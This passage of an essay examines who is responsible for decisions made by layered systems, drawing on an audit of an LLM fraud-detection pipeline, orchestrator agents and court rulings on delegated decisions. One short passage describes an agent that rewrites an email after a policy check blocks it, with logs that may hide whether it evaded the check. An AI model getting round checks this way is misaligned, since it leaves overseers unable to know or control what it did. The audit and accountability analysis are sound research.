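The shares can add up to more than 100% before the gate's negative share is included, because the gate cancels most of the judge's flags. All the judge's credit came from legitimate transactions, so every flag it contributed was a false alarm. The model that wrote the justifications had almost no influence on the flags that survived, and the researchers conclude that nobody should treat a justification as evidence of which component made the decision.

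Their third measure, mediation, separates two routes by which an early signal can affect a decision. In the pipeline, the judge sees a risk score for each transaction, and a separate rule also uses that score to determine which cases to escalate to a formal report. Chaughule and colleagues can give the judge one score and the rule another. They measure the indirect effect, which passes through the judge, by changing only the judge's score, and the direct effect, which bypasses the judge, by changing only the rule's score.

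The judge nearly always followed the score. Given identical evidence, it never flagged a transaction when shown a score of 0.1 or 0.3, and always did at 0.7 or 0.9. But the probability of a final flag rose by only 0.037 between the lowest and highest scores, because the gate rejected most of what the judge flagged. For escalation, the direct effect was 0.32 and the indirect effect was zero.

The judge resembles Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. Its evidence was mostly anonymous numerical features that it could not interpret, and the researchers grant that deferring to a fairly good detector isn't irrational in that situation. With readable evidence, a larger model did much better, but the model used in the pipeline still followed a misleading score in 96% of trials. One could test a free top the same way, by changing one panel's report without changing her access to the file and seeing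 whether her answer changed.

Chaughule and colleagues also ran shorter tests on two published systems. OCR-APT looks for cyberattacks by having a graph model pick out suspicious patterns of activity and a language model write an attack report on each. They gave the language model 26 patterns, 18 of them harmless, and it reported all 26 as attacks, so only the graph model's selection separated attacks from ordinary activity. RiskTagger has a language model grade how suspicious a cryptocurrency address looks, but its code turns every grade into the same label. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, but changed the final label for at most one in each group of 20.

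These tests were small and used an 8-billion-parameter model in place of the systems' own models, so they may understate what the language models in the original versions contribute. The main audit also covers only one pipeline in depth. In an early run, the judge seemed to have no effect at all, until the researchers discovered that the server was cutting off its instructions. The wallet rule's 94% does not mean it decides well. On new cases, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, and every flag came from the rule.

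### What stands in for someone who is missing

Shapley credit always compares a person with a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can change the result completely. In the grant, with split panels and a bound top, the credit goes like this:

| An absent checker's vote | Each yes-voter | Each dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| is always no | 0.17 | 0 |
| depends on a coin toss | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| is always yes | 0 | 0 |

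The first row suits a foundation that spends nothing until somebody approves. The last row suits an office where an application succeeds unless people object. In that office nobody gets credit for the grant, because it would have gone through without any checkers. With the coin toss, we can see the dissenters' effect, because a checker who votes no makes the grant less likely than chance would.

The free top's credit is just as fragile. It was 1/7 on the assumption that the foundation makes no grant without her. If the foundation would follow its panels in her absence, the stand-in does what she did, so her credit is 0 and the yes-voters go back to 1/6 each. Her credit changes even though she read the same three reports and signed the same grant. It depends on what the foundation does when its director is away, and its statutes may not specify this.

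Chaughule and colleagues fix their stand-ins in advance for this reason, and they also show that the measures can disagree. In one variant, the wallet rule could cancel the judge's flags as well as add its own. On eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already cancelled every flag, so the rule had none left to cancel. The rule's degree of responsibility was 0, but its Shapley credit was −1/6, because in one of the six orders in which the judge, gate and rule can join (judge, rule, gate), the rule cancels the flag before the gate arrives. The Shapley measure can therefore give the person at the top of a tree credit for a veto she never needed.

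Degree of responsibility has a similar weakness, since it depends on which alternatives the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter with a single vote and another who controls 1,000. If the large voter must cast all his votes the same way, the small voter can never change the result. If he may split them 500 to 500, the small voter's degree of responsibility becomes 1/2. So whether a node in the tree counts as responsible can depend on whether its neighbour could have given a partial answer.

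### Orchestrators

In many systems of AI agents, the top is a model, usually called an orchestrator, that splits up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and writes the final answer. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mining operations that has no analytical tools of its own. It plans, delegates and combines the results, while specialised agents do all the analysis. It is therefore the kind of top described in the relaying objection, one that can't check the answers, although it attaches to each reply a record of which agents it called.

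Designers often limit the orchestrator's view on purpose. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's result without the reasoning behind it, so that long tasks don't clutter the orchestrator's context and make it reason worse. The wording of requests then matters more, and a sub-agent may never learn what the orchestrator leaves out. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, includes rules that the orchestrator should make every request self-contained and go back to an earlier sub-agent if it already has the relevant context.

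In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that an orchestrator has "nominal authority but limited visibility into sub-agent reasoning", while a sub-agent controls its own step without knowing the wider context. He concludes that neither bears clear responsibility. He also rated four kinds of decision system by how many of six types of evidence they produce automatically, such as the reasons for a decision or a record of who overrode it. Systems of fixed rules scored five and orchestrated agents scored zero. The ratings are his own, and he tested no running system.

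His claim that nobody can attribute responsibility in such systems without records linking each agent's work to the others' fits the Bitcoin audit, which needed a full trace and the ability to rerun each part. Size is also an obstacle, because the audit ran every combination of components. Three components take 8 runs, not counting repeats. The foundation's nine checkers and free top would take 1,024, and a tree of 50 nodes about 10¹⁵, so a larger tree would require sampling or some regularity in its structure. If some nodes are another company's models, the organisation running the tree may be unable to see what they did at all.

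Missing records can also shift credit down the tree. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that records one agent calling an outside service but omits the agent that gave it the task, so the call looks like the sub-agent's own idea. In another example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or evaded the check. The person who approved the email may not have known either, so although she could have stopped it, she may have seen no reason to.

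## How courts decide whose decision it is when officials divide the work

Senior officials have long signed what other people prepared, like the person who approved the email without knowing its history. Someone who loses by the result may go to court and argue that the wrong person decided. Judges then have to apply something like the assignment test, under which the decider is the person a rule names to decide. None of the courts discussed here ruled on a decomposition tree, and most dealt with public bodies, so applying their reasoning to a private foundation's grant takes an extra step.

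### The Secretary and the stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order limiting what agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law let him set rates only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the agencies alleged that the Secretary himself had neither heard nor read any evidence or argument, and knew only what his employees had told him. The US Supreme Court ruled that the agencies must have a chance to prove this, because "the one who decides must hear".

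The Court rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, so that one official could examine the evidence and another make the findings. Judges treat the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive on the assumption that the officer who made them has studied the evidence. The Acting Secretary had heard the argument, and if he had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the job. Instead, the Secretary took responsibility for the order without having heard the argument.

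The Court still allowed officials to divide much of the work. Examiners may take evidence, subordinates may sift and analyse it, and the parties may argue in writing, as long as the officer who makes the findings considers and appraises the evidence behind them. A tree could meet this standard if its nodes passed up evidence for the top-level overseer to weigh. In the grant example, she receives only three yeses, which are conclusions. She would fail the Court's test if she were bound by them, and also if she were free to reject them but read nothing else.

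The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case again in 1938, also as *Morgan v. United States*, after the Secretary had testified. The record held about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and over 1,000 pages of statistics. He had dipped into it, taken the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the argument home to read, and discussed the case with his officials. The Bureau of Animal Industry had prepared 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few of the rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said that it very definitely was, and then, trying to be more accurate, that it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of the men in the Bureau. A conscientious free top could describe its answer in much the same way.

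The Court assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. It struck down the order because the officials who prepared the findings had also prosecuted the case, and the agencies saw the findings only when the order arrived. Five weeks later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court was stricter, objecting that the Secretary had not based the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. It is therefore unclear whether reacting to his staff's findings would have been enough if the agencies had been able to reply.

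That chance to reply would be useful in a tree too, because an applicant knows the whole project and could point out a misreading that no checker could have noticed. In Ought's experiment, anyone who had read the full review could have explained that the activists were not at school.

The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1941, after the Secretary had set rates for the same period in a new order and the agencies had questioned him at length about how he did it. The Court upheld the order and added that he should never have had to answer such questions. Judges can't be questioned about how they reached their conclusions, and the Court thought that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. Secretaries still had to consider the evidence, but the agencies lost the most direct way to find out whether a Secretary had done so. A tree's log would show which messages reached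 the top-level overseer, but not how she interpreted them.

### The minister and his officials

British courts have been more willing to let one official's judgement count as another's. The leading case is *Carltona* (1943), described in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). A wartime regulation allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the ministry requisitioned a factory for them. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a commissioner should have decided personally. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally, that there had no doubt been thousands of requisitions, and that ministers are constitutionally responsible for what their officials do. An official's decision therefore normally counts as the minister's.

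On this principle, the foundation's grant could be the director's decision even if she was on holiday when the panels voted. Her workload would be a poor excuse under the American rule, but here it is a reason to attribute the decision to her. But the principle covers members of a department for whom the minister accepts responsibility, so applying it to outside contractors or another company's models would stretch it.

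Gerry Adams's case shows a limit to the principle. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him both times. In 2009 he learned of a government lawyer's opinion from 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each such case personally. Both sides in the appeal assumed that the Secretary of State had not considered Adams's case. The UK Supreme Court held that the order was invalid and quashed the convictions.

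Lord Kerr, who wrote the judgment, relied most on the wording of the legislation. One paragraph allowed the Secretary of State to make an order where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign the order. Lord Kerr saw no reason for the legislation to separate the two steps if a junior minister could do both. He also thought that Parliament would want the Secretary of State to make such a serious decision himself, since it could keep a person in custody indefinitely without trial. This would not have overburdened the Secretary of State, because a later holder of the office had considered every such order personally.

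If the foundation's statutes allow a grant "where the director is satisfied" that the project meets the conditions, and separately let her deputy sign the letter, the same reasoning suggests that she has to be satisfied herself. It leaves open how much she must read. The Court did not need to settle this because it assumed that the Secretary of State had given Adams's case no thought at all.

According to *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, a paper from Policy Exchange, a think tank critical of the ruling, two sections of a 2023 Act on the Northern Ireland Troubles were designed to reverse the judgment retrospectively. Parliament can try to change whether, in law, the right person made an order fifty years earlier, but that wouldn't mean the Secretary of State had thought about Adams in 1973.

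### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter saying that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January and that this figure included interest. He paid that amount on time. The office later agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

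According to the evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official produced the letter by typing some details into a computer template for bulk letters, and he did not read the result before it went out. He did not know that the letter mentioned interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel that much of it.

All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that these two judges required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like an outward expression, but there had been no mental process behind it.

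Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that a person can make a decision without explicit mental engagement, or make one that doesn't match their intentions. Judges, for example, have a rule for correcting inadvertent errors in their own decisions. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, he thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown what they had put in writing by saying it wasn't what they had in mind. He also found it artificial that the tax office could keep the letter's payment arrangement but disregard the part about interest.

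The majority's test supports the view that nobody decided to make the foundation's grant. Nine checkers each reached a conclusion through a mental process, but none concluded that the foundation should pay, and a bound top did not need to conclude that either. If the foundation were an Australian public body, it might try to argue that its award letter recorded no decision. That argument would fail on Kerr's approach.

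The two cases differ, though, because the tax official never intended the template to settle anybody's interest, whereas the foundation adopted its procedure so that three yeses would produce a grant. Somebody did conclude that every project that passes all three panels should get money. The majority's test does not settle whether a conclusion about all such projects is also a conclusion about this particular project. The same question arises for Alice's team, which ruled on a year of disturbance without ever hearing of the village school.

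Legislators can avoid the problem by attributing a machine's output to a person. Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own, even if nobody has considered the individual case.

### A score that counts as a decision

Courts can also find that the decision was made before the signature. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its partners made the actual decisions.

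Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. People also have a right to information about the logic of such decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court recorded a concern raised by the German court that referred the case. If only the lender made the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it lacked the information.

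The EU court rejected SCHUFA's position. As the National Law Review reports, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly on" it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly saw that the ruling was relevant to other systems, observing that AI often prepares decisions for organisations, as credit agencies do.

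Article 22 would not cover nine human checkers. But if models sat on the foundation's panels and the director nearly always followed them, the ruling suggests that the panels' verdict on a violinist's stipend would already be a decision about the violinist, even though the director could reject it and signed every letter. One could measure her reliance on the panels by changing their reports and counting how often her answer changed, as in the audit of the Bitcoin system.

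The criterion is harder to apply to a tree than to a credit score. Any one of the three panels can cause a refusal, but approval requires all three. A panel might therefore count as having decided when it rejects the violinist but not when it approves her. In a deeper tree, each panel may also draw strongly on the nodes below it, and it is not obvious from the ruling where to stop tracing the decision down the tree.

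The United Kingdom has since changed its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A top-level overseer who copies three models' verdicts into a letter is involved, but whether her involvement is meaningful depends on much the same things that the American judges asked about the Secretary of Agriculture, such as what the official or overseer read and whether they appraised it.

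### One grant under four criteria

These criteria give different answers about the same grant, and the answers depend partly on what the top-level overseer does. The last row of the table assumes that models have replaced the checkers and that the applicant is an individual.

| Criterion | Bound top | Free top who reads only the verdicts | Free top who also weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
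| The person who signs has considered the evidence | not met | not met | met |
| A legal rule attributes the decision to her | met, if the statutes name her | met, if the statutes name her | met, if the statutes name her |
| Somebody went through a mental process and concluded that this grant should go ahead | probably not met | met, if she considered whether to accept the verdicts | met |
| She draws strongly on an earlier automated result, which then counts as a decision | met | usually met | depends on how much weight she gives the verdicts |

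Only the rule of attribution gives the same answer in all three columns, because it doesn't depend on anything that happened during the run. An applicant can use it to work out whom to complain to, but it can't show who thought the project was safe. In *Carltona* the judges knew that an assistant secretary had made the choice, and they still treated it as the Commissioners' decision. In Adams's case a junior minister may have considered the evidence carefully, but the Supreme Court did not need to know whether he had, because the law required the Secretary of State to decide personally.

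The courts wanted someone to be accountable for the decision. Lord Greene wanted a minister who would answer for the requisition, and the German court wanted a company that could explain the score. Finding that the grant is the director's decision would similarly mean that she has to defend it, but it would be weak evidence that the judgement behind it was hers.

Assigning the decision to the director can still affect who judges the next application. A director who knows she will have to defend a grant has a reason to ask how the panels voted. In this case, she would have learned that all three were divided.
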